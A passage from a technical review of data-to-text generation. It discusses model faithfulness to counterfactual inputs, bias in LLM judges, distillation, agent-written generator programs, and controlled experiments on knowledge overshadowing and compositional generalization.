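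A few errors do show stored facts overriding the input. Llama 4 Scout changed the date of the Battle of White Mountain back to 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. Researchers have studied a related effect, overshadowing, in which a frequent association displaces a rarer one. A second prompt told the models to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it appeared false. This worsened the average score by only 0.012 points and lowered Llama 4 Scout's score by 0.188.

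The obscure facts probably weakened the conflict that the experiment was meant to measure, because a model that has not stored an event's true date cannot override the false one with it. Even the best model classified only 54% of the inputs correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which Kochelka and colleagues also tested as a generator, scored 4.94 on factual inputs and 4.91 on counterfactual ones. It scored 4.93 in Upper Sorbian, so a strong model can remain faithful to its input even in a language with very little text.

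### Two judges and two penalties

The same outputs could have supported a different conclusion. With DeepSeek as the judge, the counterfactual penalty was 0.177 points instead of 0.049.

Kochelka and colleagues first chose DeepSeek as a judge and adjusted its instructions until its scores came closer to their own ratings of 540 texts. They then rated another 108 texts, not used in the adjustment, and compared several judges. Weighted kappa measures agreement between two sets of scores, counting large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 if the scores are identical and 0 if they agree no more than by chance.

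| Judge | Kappa, 540 texts | Kappa, 108 new texts | Same score as humans, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall agreement but was too expensive to run on more than 100,000 outputs, so the researchers used Kimi as the main judge. They say anonymous reviewers prompted them to use a better judge.

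DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human ratings on 81% of the 540 texts. A judge with this level of agreement can still favour one kind of input, because its errors can average out across the whole dataset. If it marks down a few more of the counterfactual texts than it should, the generators will appear weaker on those texts than they are.

The reason DeepSeek did this is less clear. It may have penalized sentences for being false in the real world, although it was instructed not to. When the researchers told it which inputs were counterfactual, its scores for those texts rose by 0.25 points, while its scores for factual texts stayed about the same. But its agreement with the human ratings got worse, so the information made it more lenient without making it more accurate. When asked to classify the sentences, it also labelled 45% of the counterfactual ones as factual, so it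 is unlikely to have penalized those for being false.

Kimi is also biased. On the texts that people had rated, it scored factual ones 0.35 points higher than the humans did, but counterfactual ones only 0.16 points higher. This 0.19-point difference is about four times the penalty Kimi measured. One cannot simply subtract the bias from the main result, because the rated texts included an unusually large share of bad ones, but it is large enough that it could explain the whole penalty.

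Counts of particular errors are even less certain. DeepSeek marked hallucinations in 11.1% of the English texts and Kimi in 3.1%, while Kimi marked about three times as many omissions as DeepSeek. A judge's overall score may also depend little on the errors it lists. In an experiment Dušek describes, deleting errors from judges' own lists before they gave a score changed the score in only 18% of cases.

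The GEM task's organizers averaged scores from four language models, which very often gave the maximum of 7. For SaarLST, the models' average score for adding nothing fell from 6.86 on factual inputs to 6.66 on counterfactual ones, while the human average fell from 5.88 to 5.33. Readers relying only on the models' scores would have underestimated the effect of counterfactual inputs.

### A large model that writes training texts for a small one

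Large models are accurate but expensive to run. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) uses a large model to write training texts for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, a method called distillation. Arun and colleagues had used BART in a similar way to train a small LSTM, but Song and colleagues do not filter out faulty texts.

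They used the five topics of Kasner and Dušek, with 100 inputs per topic for training and another 100 for testing. The large model, or teacher, was Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on WebNLG. To get more training inputs, they took subsets of the attributes in each real one. An entity e with a set of attributes A yields

```
(e, S)   for every non-empty subset S of A
```

With n attributes there are 2ⁿ − 1 subsets. For the astronaut John E Blaha, three attributes would give seven inputs:

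```
birthPlace                     birthPlace, birthDate
birthDate                      birthPlace, occupation
occupation                     birthDate, occupation
                               birthPlace, birthDate, occupation
```

The subsets separate attributes that always occur together in the real inputs. The method supplies missing combinations only when their attributes occur together in some larger input.

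A hockey game has eight blocks of data, which give 255 subsets, so 100 games became 25,500 training inputs. Listing every subset is impractical for long inputs, so the researchers drew one random subset of each size for phones, kept between 10% and 100% of the rows for health statistics, and kept a few fixed times of day for weather. They also made versions by swapping values between inputs, similar to the counterfactual inputs described above, except in the health statistics, where they changed numbers at random.

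GPT-5.1 counted the errors in the test outputs, and the table gives the average number per text. The middle four rows differ only in the inputs for which the teacher wrote training texts.

| Generator | Wikidata | Hockey | Weather | Phones | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, prompt only | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Small model, 100 real inputs | 0.25 | 0.26 | 6.78 | 1.38 | 3.94 |
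| Small model, 500 real inputs | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.79 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Small model, subsets of the 100 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2.01 | 1.12 | 1.52 |
| Small model, subsets and changed values | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Teacher (32 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1, prompt only | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |

Subsets reduced errors on every topic compared with the 100 real inputs alone. For hockey, errors fell from 0.26 to 0.04 per text. Subsets alone only matched the 500 real inputs, although Song and colleagues conclude that their method works better than collecting five times as many real inputs. Subsets and the 500 real inputs both had a combined error score of 0.20, on a scale from 0 for the best system on each topic to 1 for the worst. The score fell to 0.10 only with the changed values. With a teacher that had not been fine-tuned on WebNLG, subsets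 beat the 500 real inputs, scoring 0.30 against 0.42.

The comparison also does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. For Wikidata, subsets and changed values together produced more than 65,000 training inputs, compared with 500 real ones. Establishing that variety caused the gain would require a test with equal numbers of inputs.

Song and colleagues suggest another explanation, that subsets are simpler, so the teacher describes them more accurately and the small model learns from better texts. This is plausible for long inputs, where the teacher made errors. It does not conflict with T5's poor performance after training on at most two triples, because most of the subset collections here also include the complete input. The changed values may have helped because, when the numbers in a health chart are random, a model can reduce its training error only by copying them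 from the input.

The remaining errors were mostly contradictions. Averaged over the topics, the best small models made 1.13 per text, while three larger models made between 0.14 and 0.50. Unsupported claims fell from 0.53 per text with the prompt alone to 0.05. Weather remained the hardest topic, with at least two errors per forecast, and there the changed values made the results worse overall. In a separate check on 60 inputs, two judges found that the distilled models covered more of the content than other models of the same size, so they had not reduced their errors by leaving things out.

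GPT-4.1, the stronger model in the last row of the table, made 0.53 errors per text on the health charts, which had up to about 8,000 tokens, and 0.76 on the weather inputs, which averaged more than 3,000. It made more errors, 1.05 per text, on the phone inputs, which averaged under 1,300 tokens, so length alone does not determine the difficulty. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and is well behind the leading models of late 2026, which probably make fewer errors.

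### Generators written by agents

Another way to use a large model is to have it write a program that generates the texts. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, divided this work among several agents, which are language models with separate instructions and tasks. The agents receive triples but no human texts:

1. A test agent invents sample inputs until at least three of them contain each predicate.
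2. A design agent plans the functions of the program.
3. A programming agent writes the functions in Python, one at a time.
4. The program runs on the sample inputs, and a language model decides whether each text matches its input.
5. An analysis agent examines the failures and sends the work back for new code or a new design.

The process ends when the program passes all tests or after a set maximum number of rounds. The finished program contains no neural network. A typical program groups the triples by subject, turns each group into a clause and joins the clauses into sentences.

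Rules of this kind are well suited to unseen combinations, because a rule for birthplace works the same way whether the next fact is a birth date or an occupation. An earlier system from the same research group instead stored templates for particular combinations of predicates, and needed more than 113,000 of them for WebNLG. The agents wrote 16 programs for the same dataset, one per category, with an average length of 168 lines.

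Lango and Dušek compared these programs with a fine-tuned BART and with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which they only prompted. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Generator | Whole WebNLG test set | New categories only |
|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 43.52 | 30.52 |
| Llama 3.3, prompt only | 36.16 | 33.27 |
| Program written by GPT-4.1 agents | 39.34 | 36.15 |
| Program written by Qwen 3 agents (235 billion parameters) | 39.39 | 37.72 |

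BART performed best on the whole test set but worst on new categories. The programs' advantage on new categories should be interpreted with some caution, because a program can express only predicates for which the agents have written rules. If the agents received the predicates of the new categories in advance, they could prepare for them, as the UPF-FORGe team did in the 2017 challenge by writing templates for the evaluation data, whereas BART had no such preparation.

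Six specialists examined 100 randomly chosen inputs and the texts that three generators produced from them. They found major hallucinations in 40% of BART's texts, 5% of Llama's and none of those from the program written by GPT-4.1. With only 100 texts, finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The program omitted facts in 6% of cases, the same as Llama, but two software engineers corrected all of the program's omissions by editing its code, almost always within five minutes.

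The programs were less reliable when the form of a value changed. Some failed on the GEM inputs because the dates had a different format, which rarely causes errors in a language model. The programs' prose was also stiffer. On factual GEM inputs, an automatic judge accepted the grammar of 73% of the texts from the GPT-4.1 program and 98% of those from Llama.

The same judge also checked the texts for unsupported facts. The share of Llama's texts containing them rose from 2.7% on factual inputs to 20.9% on counterfactual ones, but was only 1.8% on fictional ones. The programs have no stored facts to insert, yet their share also rose on counterfactual inputs, by two to five percentage points. That rise may reflect the judge's bias or the awkwardness of the swapped data, but these would explain only a small part of Llama's increase. The exact figures are doubtful because the judge was Llama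 3.3 itself. The GEM inputs included people as famous as Barack Obama, whereas the Czech and Slovak facts were obscure, so stored knowledge may interfere much more when the facts are well known than the penalty of 0.049 suggests.

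## Explanations from controlled training experiments, 2024 to 2026

Llama 4 Scout changed the date of the Battle of White Mountain back to 1620, presumably because its training data paired the battle with that year many times. Outside researchers can't check this without the data. Some have therefore trained networks on artificial data, in which they know how often every combination occurs. Their experiments offer two explanations for errors on rare or absent combinations. One is overshadowing, in which the network follows a frequent pattern even though a rare detail in the input should have changed the answer. The other is poor coverage, in which the training data has few or no examples of an arrangement that the test input requires. None of these experiments involved data-to-text generation, so applying their findings to it requires some care.

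### How a frequent pattern displaces a rare one

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied questions that contain several conditions. Asked for female researchers in deep learning, a model may name Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. If A is the dominant condition (deep learning), B the neglected one (female) and y the answer, overshadowing means that

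```
p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)
```

The model answers almost as if part of the question were missing. The researchers found such cases in OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, it listed two men and a journalist along with Fei-Fei Li. By their count, the training data contained 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. They published only five such prompts, enough to show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

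*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, measures the effect with two sets of training statements. The frequent set has m statements with one answer, and the rare set has n statements with another. The prompts in the two sets differ only in a few tokens.

```
relative popularity           P = m / n

relative length               L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens)
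                                  / distinguishing tokens

relative hallucination rate   R = p(frequent answer | rare prompt)
                                  / p(frequent answer | frequent prompt)
```

In the main example, a model completes "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un, a politician. The distinguishing token is "singer", and the other six words could equally well introduce a politician, so L is (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. The numbers used here for the other two quantities are invented. If the training data has 50 such statements about politicians and 5 about singers, P is 50 / 5 = 10. If the model names Kim Jong Un for 90% of the politician prompts and 45% of the singer prompts, R is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. R is divided by the politician rate because a model that has not learned the frequent answer can't misapply it.

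### The log-linear law

To control all three influences, Zhang and colleagues built sentences from random tokens, so that no earlier knowledge could help or interfere. With P = 5, each group had five sentences with different distinguishing tokens but the same answer, and a sixth with its own answer. Each ratio had 100 groups. The researchers describe training ten models from scratch until they converged, ranging from a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models, to a 13-billion-parameter Llama. However, the paper gives the dataset's size as both 1.96 and 19.6 million tokens, and its appendix mentions fine-tuning Llama 2 on the artificial data, so the larger models may not all have started from random weights.

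The researchers varied popularity, length and the number of parameters S one at a time, and fitted a line to each result:

```
R = α log(P / P_c)        R = β log(L / L_c)        R = γ log(S / S_c)
```

The Greek letters and the values with a subscript c are constants fitted to the data. Under this law, doubling P adds the same amount, α log 2, whether P goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. The same holds for L and S, but no single formula combines the three.

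They then used the fitted lines to predict error rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. In one task, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the model had to give the location of each. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the true rate, or about 4 percentage points if the true rate is 50%.

That is a good result, but the direction of the effect is much better established than its exact shape. The law can't hold everywhere, because R levels off as it approaches 1, and the 2024 experiments don't follow it closely. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on invented events and dates, R was 50.4% at a ratio of 25 to 1, 58.8% at 50 to 1 and 70.5% at 100 to 1. The first doubling added 8.4 percentage points and the second added 11.7. Under the law, the two increases would be equal.

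The networks in these experiments had been trained on the rare sentences they got wrong. Overshadowing is therefore an explanation for failures on rare combinations. It doesn't cover absent combinations, because n is then zero and P is undefined.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to overgeneralization, with the network extending a well-learned pattern to prompts where it does not belong. They support this with an upper bound on the prediction error for frequent statements. One of its terms is

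```
√( log(1/δ) / 2m )
```

where δ sets the confidence level. The term shrinks as m grows, and another shrinks as L grows. This makes it plausible that the frequent pattern spreads more easily, but a lower bound on errors for frequent statements does not imply more errors for rare ones. The derivation also treats everything except m and L as constant, so it does not explain an effect of model size.

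### Whether larger models overshadow more

Both papers conclude that larger models overshadow more. The table gives R in percent for some of the models in the 2024 experiment on random tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Ratio 10:1 | Ratio 100:1 | Average of four ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
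| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 78.5 | 100.0 | 90.3 |

Within the Pythia family, the average hardly changed between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and at a ratio of 100 to 1 the smallest model did worse than the largest. Most of the increase comes from the comparison with Llama 2, which differs from Pythia in more than size.

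The rate of overshadowing also depends on when in training it is measured. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained four Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar artificial data and measured overshadowing after every pass through the data. The rate climbed to nearly 100% and later fell, and both changes came earlier in larger models. The researchers' explanation is that frequent sentences account for most of the training error at first, so the network learns those first. Rare sentences then make up a larger share of the remaining error, and the network starts to learn them too. A larger model can therefore show more overshadowing than a smaller one early in training and less later.

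Larger models also recall more facts overall. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. Across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of publications on the topic, and the two together explained 60% of the variation. The lower accuracy on rare topics is consistent with overshadowing.

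The evidence is mixed on whether models' wrong answers tend to be more popular than the correct ones. According to *Popular but Wrong* (2025), 40% to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer. That range includes 50%, so it only weakly supports a general bias towards popular answers. Overshadowing depends on how often an answer occurs together with the subject of the question, and only 20% to 40% of the wrong answers did so more often than the correct answer. By contrast, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that on questions comparing two scientists, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

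Most of these tests require a model to recall the answer from training. For example, a question about where an event took place does not contain the answer, "Istanbul". A data-to-text generator has the fact in its input and only needs to express it. In 2026, Kochelka and colleagues found across nine models that larger ones were more faithful at this task. Both findings can hold because a larger model may have stronger habits from training and also be better at copying from its input. But the size law can't be used to make predictions about data-to-text generation, where copying seems to matter more.

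### Subtracting the frequent answer

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a decoding method, CoDA, that needs no further training. It removes one token at a time from the prompt and compares the model's predictions with and without it. If removing a token barely changes the predictions, the token is probably overshadowed. The program then scores each plausible next token y by how much the full prompt X favours it over the shortened prompt X′:

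```
score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)
```

In an invented example, a model gives Kim Jong Un a probability of 0.50 and an actual singer 0.10 when the prompt includes "singer", and 0.60 and 0.02 when it doesn't. Using natural logarithms, Kim scores log(0.50 / 0.60) = −0.18 and the singer scores log(0.10 / 0.02) = 1.61, so the program picks the singer. A separate rule handles tokens that are plausible only with the full prompt.

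The abstract reports gains of 27.9%, 13.1% and 18.3% on three datasets. These are percentage points of exactly correct answers, each from the best case for that dataset:

| Test | Model | Ordinary decoding | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-token sentences | Mistral 7B | 21.6% | 49.5% |
| Proverbs with a changed ending | Llama 2 7B | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| Questions about an altered document | Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 26.8% |

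The last test is the closest to data-to-text generation. The researchers replaced a name in a document with another, and the model had to answer with the new name. Under ordinary decoding, Llama 2 did so in 8.5% of cases, although that name was in its prompt. With CoDA, nearly three quarters of the answers were still wrong. Stored associations can evidently override a prompt in an older, small model.

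A similar method could in principle detect when a text is about to omit a triple, by checking whether removing the triple changes the model's predictions. It would need at least one extra run of the model per triple, and removing a triple that the text has already stated would also have little effect on the next word. Zhang and colleagues did not try this on structured inputs.

### Measuring gaps in the training data

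*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most careful experiments on absent combinations. The networks apply a sequence of simple functions to a string of letters, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Every test sequence is new, but each function in it occurs in training.

The researchers measure coverage in two ways. Position-wise shift compares how often each function occurs first, second, third and so on in the training and test data. Pair-wise shift compares how often one function directly follows another. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

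```
shift = sum over items of   test share × ln(test share / training share)
```

The result is zero if the shares are equal, and it grows when items that are rare in training are common in the test data. For positions, the researchers calculate it at each position and average the values.

Take three functions, A, B and C, each used once per sequence. The training data contains every order except the one in the test:

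```
training    CAB   BCA   ACB   CBA   BAC
test        ABC
```

In the test sequence A comes first, B second and C third. Each of these placements occurs in one of the five training sequences, a share of 0.2, so every position contributes 1 × ln(1 / 0.2) = 1.61, and the position-wise shift is 1.61. The training sequences also contain ten neighbouring pairs, of which AB and BC each occur once. In the test data, each makes up half of the pairs. The pair-wise shift is therefore

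```
0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1)  +  0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1)  =  1.61
```

Removing CAB from the training data gives each placement a share of one in four and lowers the position-wise shift slightly, to ln 4 = 1.39. But AB appeared only in CAB, so its training share drops to zero. The formula then divides by zero, and the pair-wise shift is infinite.

The published formula does not correct for pairs absent from the training data. The value is infinite whether one pair is absent or a hundred, and it is always infinite for new sequences of only two functions, because each such sequence is itself an absent pair. Pruthi and colleagues largely avoid the problem by skewing the data without excluding anything outright. At the strongest setting, they sample favoured functions 220 times as often as the others, though a finite sample may still miss some pairs. Anyone who applied the measure to WebNLG, where most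 possible pairs of predicates are absent, would need to correct for zeros or instead report the share of test pairs that never occur in training.

### New sequences that compute old functions

Pruthi and colleagues compared direct models, which train only on the final output, with step-by-step models, which also train on the output of every function along the way. Most were small three-layer Transformers trained from scratch on 100,000 examples.

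One experiment used six functions, each of which replaces every letter in a string with another according to a fixed random table. Applying several functions in sequence is equivalent to applying a single new table. The networks trained on 80% of the possible sequences. Models that gave the answer directly learned these sequences perfectly and applied them to new strings with at least 90% accuracy, but scored zero on the other 20% of sequences, at every length from two to six functions. Models that worked step by step were nearly perfect on those held-out sequences.

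Direct models seemed to do far better with more varied functions such as sorting, and often got most new sequences right. The researchers attribute this to composition equivalence, where different sequences compute the same overall function. For example, picking the most frequent letter and then sorting gives the same result as sorting first and then picking, because a single letter is always in order. A network that has learned one sequence can therefore answer the other without combining functions.

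To remove this advantage, they grouped equivalent sequences and kept each group entirely in either the training or the test data. Accuracy on sequences of six functions was then 0.4%, compared with 22% when 60% of the test sequences had an equivalent in training and 78% when all of them did. Fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3, a pretrained model with a billion parameters, showed the same trend.

The result depends on when two sequences count as equivalent. The main experiments required matching outputs on only 1% of strings. Stricter definitions gave quite different results:

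| Outputs must match on at least | Accuracy, no equivalents in training | Accuracy, all with equivalents in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of strings | 4% | 70% |
| 50% of strings | 28% | 84% |
| 95% of strings | 84% | 91% |

Under the last definition, a test set could appear to contain only new functions and still yield 84%, because many of its sequences nearly match ones in training. (The 0.4% and 4% come from separate runs.)

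Sequences in the same group tend to end with the same functions, so withholding a group also removes particular functions from particular positions. Some of the drop may come from this poor coverage rather than from the new overall function. The letter tables avoid this problem, so they are the stronger evidence that direct models can't produce new functions.

The researchers also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict the output of real computer programs. Accuracy on a programming problem improved substantially when the training data included other solutions to the same problem, and only slightly when it did not. They could not control the structure of these programs, so they do not claim that equivalence is the only cause.

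Training on intermediate outputs did not prevent errors caused by poor coverage. Step-by-step models trained on one sequence length lost accuracy on lengths further from it. When researchers increased position-wise shift, accuracy fell steadily in both kinds of model. The strongest skew also reduced the number of distinct training sequences from 360 to 50. With the more varied functions, this reduction did not explain all of the loss, because accuracy was still lower than with equally small training sets that had no skew. Pair-wise shift reduced accuracy less with the letter tables, where step-by-step models stayed accurate until pairs were missing altogether.

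### Substituted and omitted facts in generated texts

Overshadowing fits errors in which a common fact replaces a rare one. For example, an early network wrote Fitzbillies, a frequent name in its training data, instead of Cocum. Poor coverage predicts that the network will make errors on Cocum, but not which name it will write instead. The law does not strictly apply to this example, because Cocum had no training examples.

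The same mechanism may produce some of the subtler errors of recent models. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned T5 models with prompted language models on WebNLG and found "county seat" in outputs where the input had only "largest city", and "plays for" where it had only "club". In each case a familiar, more specific phrase replaced a vaguer one. One researcher checked two systems' outputs for the same 110 inputs, and another settled the disputed cases. Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, added unsupported details in nine texts but never contradicted the input. T5-large contradicted the input or corrupted a name in ten texts and added unsupported details in three. Two automatic judges caught only one of the twelve additions, so automatic scores probably make prompted models look more faithful than they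 are.

Omission is harder to attribute, although the 2024 definition seems to cover it. If the model writes the same text whether or not a triple is in the input, the text omits that triple. A model that ignores a condition in a question still has to give an answer, so it gives a wrong one, whereas a model describing several facts can leave out the fact it ignores.

Calling an omission "overshadowing" only describes it in other terms. To show that overshadowing is the cause, experiments would have to find that generators mainly drop facts that rarely accompany the rest of the input in training, and none of these experiments tested that. Many omissions have a simpler cause, which is training examples whose texts leave out part of the input. On the E2E dataset, most omissions disappeared once researchers corrected those examples.

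The law predicts, more specifically, that a triple is more likely to be lost in a larger input, because each of n equally long triples has relative length L = n. Priyanka and colleagues found that the share of T5-large's texts with a missing triple rose from 3% for inputs of one or two triples to 27% for four or more. Larger inputs also offer more chances to omit something, but that does not seem to explain the whole increase. The 3% rate implies that T5-large loses about 2% of triples. If that rate were constant, only about 10% of texts with five triples and 13% of those with seven would have an omission.

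Poor coverage predicts the same increase, since large sets of triples are rarer in training than small ones. The 2023 T5 experiment favours coverage as the explanation. A T5 trained on sets of at most two triples was tested on the same inputs as one trained on sets of up to seven. L was therefore the same, but faithfulness differed greatly. The first T5 had never had to write about a third fact, which is a gap in position-wise coverage. The gain from randomly splitting inputs also favours coverage.

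The clearest case of an absent pair is the 2018 experiment in which no training input combined a high price with a high rating. The network described that pair with phrases such as "high cost and cost", which don't seem to come from a common fact displacing a rare one.

Missing pairs do not always hurt performance so much. The models that Xu and Wang trained without the test pairs lost only a few PARENT points, though their training data may still have covered the sentence patterns.

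It is unclear from the 2026 faithfulness ratings which kind of error is more common, because the two judges that Kochelka and colleagues used disagreed. Small models omitted facts more often than they added or substituted an entity according to Kimi, but less often according to DeepSeek.

### An experiment that would separate the two

The two explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because relative popularity and coverage shift are both logarithmic measures. Both increase as a combination becomes rarer. The explanations differ on whether the remaining examples compete with the rare combination.

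Suppose a training set has 100 texts that mention a birthplace. One combines it with an occupation, and the test requires that combination. In one version of the data, the other 99 texts all combine the birthplace with a birth date. In another, they combine it with 33 different facts, three times each. The rare pair appears in 1% of the texts in both versions, so its contribution to the pair-wise shift is the same, ln(1 / 0.01) = 4.61. The most frequent competing pair is 99 times as frequent as the rare one in the first version and three times as frequent in the second.

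If overshadowing is the main cause, the first version should produce many more errors, and the generator should often write a birth date where the occupation belongs. If only the rarity of the pair matters, the two versions should do about equally well. A third possibility is that the network learns from the varied data to treat a birthplace as a separate piece, as the experiments on variety suggest. The second version would do better in that case too, so the researchers would have to check which wrong facts appear as well as count the errors.

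### From functions to sentences

Researchers who train networks on sequences of functions instead of human-written text can list every possible combination, choose exactly which ones to leave out of training, and check each answer automatically. The experiments with letter tables show that a Transformer can learn every training combination, apply it to new strings and still fail on every new combination. High accuracy on familiar combinations therefore does not show that a network has learned to combine their parts.

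But the zero scores should not be used to predict how faithful generated texts will be. Each function in a sequence works on the result of the one before, and only one final answer is correct, so a single mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. Facts about a person do not depend on each other like this. A generator can state the birthplace in one sentence and the occupation in the next, in either order, and be faithful even if it has never combined them.

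A text generator also resembles the step-by-step models more than the direct ones, because it writes one word at a time and its earlier sentences show which facts it has already stated. The relevant finding for a plain list of facts is therefore that step-by-step models handled new sequences well as long as coverage was good.

A generator is closer to a direct model, however, when it must determine how facts relate before writing them, because it writes down no intermediate result. To produce "low rating and cost", for example, it must detect that the two values are equal before it writes the first word of the phrase, and to use "but" correctly, it must identify which facts contrast. In the weather replies, the ordinary tree generator did worse on inputs with discourse relations, which fits this pattern, although those inputs also tended to be larger.

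The idea of equivalence also applies here. Reordering the same triples produces a new input string, but a text written for the old order would still be correct. Similarly, if only the astronaut's name changes, the same sentence pattern would work with the new name. Such inputs are therefore a weaker test than they appear to be. A stricter test would use inputs that need a sentence pattern missing from the training texts. The weather experiment came close to this by ignoring values when it compared trees.

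For large language models, even that test is hard to build. Pruthi and colleagues trained most of their networks from scratch on strings of letters, but a pretrained model may have learned the required sentence pattern from any web page, even if the pattern is absent from its fine-tuning data. Researchers also cannot calculate coverage shift or relative popularity for data that the developer has not released.
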